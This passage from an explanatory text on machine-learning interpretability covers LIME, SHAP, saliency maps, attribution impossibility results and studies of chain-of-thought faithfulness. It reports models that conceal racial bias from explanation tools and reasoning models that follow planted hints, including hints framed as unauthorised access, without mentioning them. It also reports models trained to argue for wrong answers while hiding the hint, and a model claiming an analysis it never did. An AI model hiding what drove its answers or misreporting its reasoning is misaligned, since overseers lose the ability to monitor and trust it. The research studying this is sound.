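The players may have improved without learning the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player would notice that the natural move was often wrong and look harder for a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. But these players had missed three-quarters of the first puzzles, so a general hint to look for strange moves could have helped them a lot. The final puzzles might also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and used only four per concept at each stage.

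The experiments with networks dealt with this problem by training some students on random positions. The grandmaster study had no such comparison. A larger study could show some players AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and test them on another. If these players improved as much as those tested on the concept they were shown, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's general style.

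The players' comments do show that they could follow individual plans. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. Both routes put the bishop on e3, but AlphaZero's also draws Black's pawn to h6, which exposes the king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for two less valuable pieces and gets the better position. If the pawn had not moved to h6, White would be losing. A player who understands this knows why the plan works and can check it by analysing the game.

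It is less clear that the players learned what this plan has in common with the others. A second puzzle for the same concept has a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from none of four correct to two of four. But the researchers say that what the two puzzles have in common is not immediately clear, and that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concept. With FunSearch's symmetry, by contrast, people could state the pattern exactly, check it against the whole set and use it to build larger sets.

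The scores also don't show that AlphaZero chose these moves because of the concept. The researchers selected a direction that ranks the chosen continuation above worse ones, but other directions might rank them the same way. To test whether the selected direction influences AlphaZero's play, someone would have to change the network's activity along it and see whether the moves change.

The players could also try positions that closely resemble the puzzles but where the concept's plan fails. Players who had only learned to prefer surprising moves would tend to choose the plan anyway, while those who understood the concept should reject it.

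## Explaining a model's decisions from outside

The researchers who studied AlphaZero could read every number inside the network, but a bank's regulator or a doctor using a commercial diagnostic program usually can't. Many popular explanation methods therefore need little more than the finished model and one input. They produce a *feature attribution*, a list of numbers showing how much each *feature* of the input contributed to the output. A feature might be an applicant's income or a word in a document.

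### Fitting a simple model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A complicated model may behave simply close to any one input, much as a curve looks straight under magnification. Suppose a program has classified a message as atheist rather than Christian. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the program on each. It then looks for a weighted sum of a few words that roughly reproduces the program's outputs, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. The weights in this sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses

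$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $z$ is an altered copy of it. The vector $z'$ records which words the copy keeps. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets less like $x$. The candidates $g$ are simple models, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises the more complicated ones, for example by ruling out any that use more than ten words. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

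Ribeiro and his colleagues first tried LIME on models simple enough that they already knew which features mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of them. They also described cases where it must fail. No choice of patches can explain why a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", for example. A weighted sum also won't fit a model whose output curves sharply even close to the input. And because LIME draws its copies at random, a second run can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this and other kinds of uncertainty.

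### Sharing out the credit

LIME's users have to choose the closeness measure and the penalty by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method with firmer foundations, called SHAP. It uses the *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team, and $v(S)$ is the output to expect from the model when it has only the features in the set $S$. With $n$ features in a set $F$, feature $i$ receives

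$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the features could join.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this method splits a model's output into a sum of feature contributions with three properties. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. An absent feature contributes nothing. If the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's contribution does not fall.

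That proof takes $v$ as given. Most models need a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what to put in place of the missing ones.

### One model with two correct explanations

A tiny model shows how much depends on this decision. It takes two features and returns the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ (a variant of a model in Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*). In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, so the average output is 0. The output to explain is $f(1, 1) = 1$.

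The *conditional* choice of $v$ fills in a missing feature using only the cases in the data that match the features present, while the *marginal* choice uses all the cases.

| Features the model has | Conditional $v$ | Marginal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ in one row. If $x_2 = 1$, every matching case also has $x_1 = 1$, so the conditional value is 1. Across all the data, $x_1$ averages 0. There are only two orders in which the features can join, so the Shapley values are

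$$\begin{aligned}
\text{conditional:}\quad & \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12, & \phi_2 &= \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12,\\
\text{marginal:}\quad & \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, & \phi_2 &= \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Both sets of Shapley values are correct, and each adds up to 1. But if $x_2$ were a loan applicant's postcode, she would conclude from the conditional values that it accounted for half of the decision, and from the marginal values that it played no part.

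Janzing and his colleagues prefer the marginal answer, because changing $x_2$ alone never changes the output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which amounts to using marginal averages. Janzing and his colleagues therefore think that parts of the software were right even though they departed from the definition, and that attempts to improve the approximation made it worse.

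The conditional answer is useful too, because it can help reveal that a model is using one feature as a stand-in for another, as when lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). But it also depends on which features the analyst lists. If someone adds a third copy of $x_1$ to the example, each feature gets $\tfrac13$, although the model has not changed. Partly overlapping features cause a similar problem. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), each of three features is the previous one plus noise, and only the third affects the outcome directly. Once the third is available, the other two add nothing to the prediction, yet together they receive nearly two-fifths of the credit.

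Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, concluded that the right choice depends on the purpose. They compared a credit-risk problem with a biology problem, and a different choice worked better for each. Their conclusion seems right, but users still have to work out which question they are asking. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the choice as one of SHAP's settings, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls it a "source of controversy".

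Another problem with the marginal choice is that the software has to run the model on inputs such as $(1, -1)$, which never occur. Training does nothing to make the model behave sensibly on such inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided real cases purely by race or sex but whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. They used records of criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. In the simplest version, a harmless feature ranked first in LIME's explanations in 91% to 100% of test cases, and race or sex no longer ranked first in SHAP's in 84% to 100%. Deceiving SHAP also changed some of the models' decisions, which then matched the original biased ones in only 75% to 91% of cases. Researchers were still working on defences in *SHLIME* (2025).

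### Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations

For images, people often use a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other kinds modify the gradient to get a cleaner picture.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the model learned should change drastically. Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM methods did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every layer had random weights.

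Another test used models trained on images with shuffled labels. These models memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the model had learned to recognise it. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using any trained model, produced very similar pictures. The faulty maps probably convinced people because they highlighted outlines, such as that of a bird, where a sensible viewer would look.

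*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomised weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data. Guided BackProp also passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method that fails on a given task is no use for finding faults in that model. Even if it passes, it might still highlight the wrong pixels, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

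Even an accurate saliency map shows only which part of the image mattered. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps of the same dog photograph that look essentially the same, although one marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change to an input that would have reversed the decision. Rudin's example is a refused applicant who would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Anyone with access to the model can check this by submitting the altered application. In the two-feature example, changing $x_1$ reverses the output and changing $x_2$ does not, so the model must be using $x_1$. But finding the smallest change requires a way to compare $1,000 of debt with, for example, another year in a job. Rudin objects that this comparison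 may differ from person to person and may depend on circumstances not recorded in the bank's database.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most minded if the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature had counted for or against the decision. They did not mind if only the numbers differed, since different methods use different scales.

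The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on four datasets. The amount of disagreement varied a lot:

- On records of criminal defendants with only seven features, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods gave rankings that ran in opposite directions for some defendants.
- On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position and direction of fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words.
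- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Pixel by pixel, two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

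The methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, while SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features, so a feature can matter by one measure and not by the other. But people who just want "the important features" have no reason to expect that the method they picked measures what they want to know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That would spare practitioners from having to choose a method, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

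Better methods would not remove all of the instability either. In the two-feature example, a model that returns $x_2$ makes exactly the same predictions on real data as the one that returns $x_1$, so training could produce either. A faithful ranking would put $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other, so it could flip whenever someone retrained the model. A stable ranking would have to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general proof, checked in Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features overlap like this.

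### An impossibility theorem

Many people read an attribution as a prediction. If income has a large positive attribution, they expect a higher income to raise the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined when such inferences are justified for methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular gradient method, are both complete and linear.

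Two models with a single feature show the difficulty. The baseline input is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. Model A returns $x$. Model B returns $3x$ up to $x = \tfrac12$ and $2 - x$ after that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so a complete method has to give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But slightly increasing the applicant's value raises the score under A and lowers it under B.

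The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any local behaviour in question with a simple bent line elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks are. Now suppose someone looks only at the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let *specificity* be the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model, and *sensitivity* the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one. Then, however cleverly the person uses the attribution,

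$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives $\tfrac12$ for each, so no way of using the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. As in the example, the proof works by adjusting a model far from the input until it has any desired attribution. By the same argument, a feature with an attribution of zero can still have an effect. Ruishan Liu and colleagues had inferred from Shapley values near zero that some clinical trial eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

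These guarantees have to hold for every model in the family, including contrived ones, so SHAP might still do well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether explanation methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes up to a tenth of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, perhaps because those models were fairly simple, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

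They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. One of their examples tests whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark. If the limit on how steeply the output can change is known, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works for a narrow question but not for a broad one, such as what matters to the model.

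### Using a readable model instead

Rudin thinks that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation always matched the original model, it could replace that model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for a tenth of the people concerned, and nobody knows who they are.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while naming the wrong features. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

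Her alternative comes from a program called CORELS, which searches for the list of rules that minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Like LIME's $\Omega$, the penalty favours simpler models, but it applies to the model that makes the decision instead of an approximation to it, so the explanation cannot differ from the model. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

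These rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin suggests a law banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

The usual objection to readable models is that they must be less accurate, which Rudin calls a myth. Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, started from the view that the best results on large datasets often come from models that even experts struggle to interpret. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. She also reports that readable models predict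 rearrest about as accurately as standard machine-learning methods. This is good evidence for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, and she is right that many high-stakes decisions rest on such tables.

It is much weaker evidence for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains with images, but argues that designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to show people how much each patch contributed. Its maps of these contributions changed a great deal when the researchers randomised its weights, as they should. Still, knowing which patches counted explains much less than three rules that a defendant could dispute in court, and no comparable set of rules can do what a language model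 does.

Another reply is that an imperfect explanation may be good enough for a limited purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but the study had no group that took a second look without explanations, so the explanations may not account for all of it.

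Rudin similarly concedes that even an explanation method would have exposed the problem with a network that relied on the word "portable" on X-ray images instead of the image of the patient.

Finding a fault is easier than showing that there is none. Once LIME has highlighted the snow, anyone can test its effect by giving the classifier a picture of a husky on snow, and the result doesn't depend on LIME's reliability. A list of harmless features suggests no comparable test, and the explanations of the models that Slack and colleagues built were lists of this kind. Yet the version that fooled LIME on the defendants' records labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. A regulator could have discovered this without any explanation method, by counting the model's decisions by race.

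## Whether language models mention what changed their answers

A regulator can test a bank's model by changing one fact about an applicant and seeing whether the decision changes. Researchers can check language models further because these models also write out reasons. If adding a sentence to a question changes the answer, a researcher can read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions that sentence.

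### The hint test

Researchers usually run this check on multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see that an answer has changed. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves to C.
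4. Count how many of the kept cases have a chain of thought that mentions the hint. Another language model usually does the reading.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, and a hint changes its answer to the hinted option in 200 cases. The rate of mentioning the hint is calculated from only those 200 cases, so if the chain of thought mentions the hint in 50 of them, the rate is 50/200, or 25%.

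Some of the 200 changes may be due to chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose another 60 answers moved to the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, about 30 to each. Then roughly 30 of the 200 would probably have moved to the hinted option without the hint. That leaves about 170 changes caused by the hint, and the rate could be as high as 50/170, or 29%.

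Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they gave models worked examples in which the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern, or told the models that an authority had given a particular answer. These additions shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

### Anthropic's study of two reasoning models

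Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which both write long chains of thought before answering. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or a label that looked like part of the question's file. Others gave the answer after a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system.

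On average across all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not a way of saving space.

The researchers expected a model to mention hints more often if it relied more on its chain of thought, so they trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, with relative increases of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The rate then levelled off at 28% on general exam questions and 20% on graduate-level science questions, even with much more training.

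In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the question is about what increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. In its chain of thought, the model argues at length that fish is correct and never mentions the hint.

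### Why later studies report different rates

Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 498 questions with six types of hint. Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, excluding one hint type that only reordered the options. By Young's main count, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size.

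Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models and reports a rate of only 20.7%. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. All four studies included R1, and their figures for it differ enormously:

| Study | What the researchers counted | R1's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changed answers, hints to right and wrong options | 39% |
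| Mehta | All trials with a hint | 32.3% |
| Young, one language model as judge | Changed answers, hints to wrong options | 74.8% |
| Young, phrase matching and a panel of judges | Changed answers, hints to wrong options | 94.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | A strong harmful hint | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful hints | under 2% |

Mehta's figure of 20.7% is low partly because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one, the question was what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model explained gross domestic product, chose the correct option and did not mention the tag. The tag had not changed the answer, but leaving it out still lowers Mehta's rate. The figure therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 25%.

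The results also depend on how the chains of thought are judged. Young's phrase-matching method accepted a chain of thought if it contained words such as "professor said", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For hints citing a professor, phrase matching with the panel accepted 97.3% of the chains of thought, and the single judge accepted 53.9%. When the method changes, Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B falls from third to ninth, although Young writes that the models' relative rankings stay stable.

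Young gives two other possible reasons why R1 scored so much higher than in Anthropic's study: the hints were more explicit, and the supplier may have updated the model. Results from Cornish and Rogers suggest a further reason, which is that Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, while some of Anthropic's pointed to right ones. A misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working and so gives it more to discuss, whereas a helpful one can pass without comment. Cornish and Rogers found that R1 rechecked its answers significantly less when it had a helpful hint, even though it hardly ever mentioned the hint.

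Studies also differ on which types of hint models acknowledge more often. In Young's study, models acknowledged hints about unauthorised access most often, at 79.4%, and hints about their own supposed earlier answer least often, at 35.5%. In Anthropic's study, R1 mentioned the group of hints that included unauthorised access less often than its average.

Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the reasoning text referred to the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who sees only a model's final answer would therefore miss most of these references.

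### Asking models to report hints

Mehta tried to raise the rate by telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, but this made no clear difference (21.8% against 20.7%). Instructing models to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but only to 85–90% in a follow-up experiment. When the question contained no hint, models given the same instruction still seemed to report a hint in 68.2% of trials.

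That last figure is doubtful because Mehta's program counted any reply containing a word such as "hint" or "metadata" as mentioning the hint, even a reply like "I see no hints here". The instruction may still make answers worse. In a separate comparison, correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7% and models followed the misleading hints more often, although Mehta did not match the questions between conditions.

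Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and in 99.4% of the ordinary trials they said they had. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and deliberately didn't mention them. But the question is leading, as Mehta acknowledges, and a model can notice a hint without relying on it. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Mehta lists 382 answers that followed a hint without mentioning it, and classes 317 of them as cases where the model denied it afterwards. Yet only about 33 of the follow-up replies failed to confirm that there was a hint. Perhaps the other replies denied that the hint had any influence.

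In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought telling it to leave out an expected part of the answer, such as Einstein. They gave both mild reasons, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and extreme ones, such as a declared hatred of humans. The inserted reasoning shaped the output, but the models did not disclose its influence.

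### Evidence from the second half of 2026

The newest models still have this problem, although most of the evidence comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what three companies had disclosed by mid-October in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, meaning that reading the model's chain of thought is less useful for detecting misbehaviour than it was with earlier models. OpenAI's tests also suggest that the chain of thought is less faithful in some situations than that of a previous-generation model. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's chain of thought as legible and informative but harder to monitor than before, and its safety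 reports do not include systematic tests of faithfulness.

The companies test faithfulness in different ways, so their results can't be ranked or compared with the 25% and 39% from 2025. Davies and Bearman add that outside researchers can't repeat the tests without access to the raw chain of thought. They recommend that companies give qualified outsiders this access.

Researchers can test open-weight models without the developer's help. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026) tested 15 of them on 5,100 cases that are closer to everyday use than exam questions with planted answers. Each case contained a preference that the model might follow. The preference was stated or implied, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool the model had called.

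All 15 models were less likely to write that they were following the preference when it came from a tool or when they had to infer it. They were also more likely to follow a preference without mentioning it when it came from a tool. The cause could be how developers train models to report information from different sources, or the judge may have missed some of the phrasing used for tools. If the difference is real, it matters for models that work through long tasks, because much of what they read comes from tools.

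### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, which are artificial. The researchers asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, putting each question in a separate conversation.

One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again answered no, but its reasoning was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks reasonable by itself,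 but a model that consistently applied either one would not produce this pattern.

The researchers used 4,834 pairs of questions about facts such as locations and release dates, and collected ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, such as nine correct answers out of ten on one and three out of ten on the other.
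- The model leaned towards yes or towards no across all the questions of that type.
- The question with more wrong answers was the one where the correct answer went against that lean.

Among the 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04%, or two pairs. The same Claude model omitted three-quarters of the hints in Anthropic's study. A hint test deliberately gives the model something to leave out, so its result does not show how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use. But the test by Arcuschin and colleagues can detect only biases that make a model contradict itself, and a model could have many others.

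The researchers mention another possible explanation, that different wording leads a model to recall different facts. In about half of the flagged pairs (the median across models), the model changed a fact, such as a film's release date, but not its type of argument. In 18% (also a median), only the argument changed, which different recall can't explain. The researchers also estimate that about 2% of the pairs in their data remain ambiguous. Several models have overall rates below 2%, so ambiguous pairs could account for some of the lowest figures.

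They found a different fault in answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ the equation

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

has a solution in positive whole numbers. For $n = 1$ it does, since $2\cdot 3 + 3\cdot 2 = 4\cdot 3$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, then tried $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ for $n = 2$. The left side is 14, which is not four times a square. It went on to write that "careful examination of the constraints" had shown that there were no solutions for any larger $n$. The final answer, $n = 1$, is correct, but one failed example can't rule out all the others, and no such examination appears in the text.

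When the researchers showed this step to the same model in a new conversation, it classified the step as invalid. Similar shortcuts appeared in answers to problems from the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, so memorised solutions can't explain all of them. Models trained to reason at length took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same companies.

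### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still reflect much of what produced the answer, because a model's computation is spread across a whole network and no short text can include all of it. Similarly, a doctor's letter might list the symptoms that support a diagnosis without mentioning that a colleague suggested it. The letter would be incomplete, but the symptoms might be real and might have influenced the doctor.

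A hint may also be too minor to mention. Cases count only if the hint changed the answer, but it can do that without being the main reason. If a model is almost evenly divided between B and C, a weak hint toward C is enough to change its answer, and most of its reasons for choosing C may be the ones it wrote down.

Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on chains of thought that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots. A chain passed if the answer changed, because this showed that the text had contributed to the original answer. For three small models, more than 20% of the failed chains passed in many of the settings, and up to 60% passed in one setting. For a larger model, as many as 72% passed, although almost none did with one type of hint.

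They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $c$ the chain of thought that the model writes for it. Let $c_h$ be the chain of thought it writes when the hint is present, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. The *indirect effect* is the average over many questions of

$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

To measure how much the written reasoning alone shifts the answer, the researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the reasoning that the model wrote when the question included the hint. If the probability of the hinted answer rises from, say, 10% to 35%, the text alone accounts for 25 percentage points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the text did not mention the professor.

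These results are good evidence that the text often affects the answer, but they don't show that it gives the real reason for the answer. A long argument that fish causes cancer would push a model towards "fish" even if the model wrote it only because of the hint. The text would then have a large indirect effect while leaving out the hint, which is what a reader most needs to know about.

Their other main argument is that models often mention a hint if they get enough attempts. For one small model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned it was close to 90%. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single chains are merely incomplete. However, this chance rises with more attempts whenever a mention is possible at all. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

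$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

A user normally reads one chain of thought, and in this example 87% of chains would leave out the hint. The researchers also attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight limits on length, but they drew more chains rather than longer ones, and Anthropic found that chains that didn't mention the hint were longer. The researchers' judge was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed 69% of the actual ones. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the tests that remove or alter the reasoning, using chains that contained none of the hint's words, but their figures for repeated attempts still depend on that judge.

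A better reason for optimism is that models usually don't need to reason in a hint test, because they can repeat the answer in the prompt without working anything out. Anthropic accepts that its questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. When a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, part of the computation has to happen in the text, so the text may reveal a lot even if it leaves some things out. Anthropic did find that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, but the hints gave away the answers to those questions too. A fairer test would use a hint that takes several written steps to decode.

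An omission matters most to someone who needs the missing fact, such as a loan applicant who asks whether her postcode affected the decision. Omissions also make models harder to monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* found that an automated monitor reading the transcripts performed worse in the conditions where models more often followed a preference without mentioning it.

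A model that mentioned every hint could still be unfaithful in other ways. Davies and Bearman note that a model may need to write a chain of thought to reach its answer even though the words don't describe the computation. They add that the exact choice of words may carry information that a reader can't see. Researchers can check for this by rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning and seeing whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish results from several kinds of test, but no leading developer yet reports a full set.

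## Whether self-explanations help predict what a model will do

A hint test shows whether an explanation left out one planted fact, but not how much the rest of the explanation reveals about the model. To measure that, researchers have returned to simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal tested it with undergraduates, but in most newer studies another language model makes the predictions.

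### Measuring the gain

Suppose a language model reads a patient's record, answers that the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A *predictor* sees the record and the answer, and guesses how the model will answer for a similar patient who is ten years older. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Researchers then give the model the older patient's record and check both guesses.

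Let $a_0$ be the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $a_1$ its accuracy with them. The *normalised gain* is

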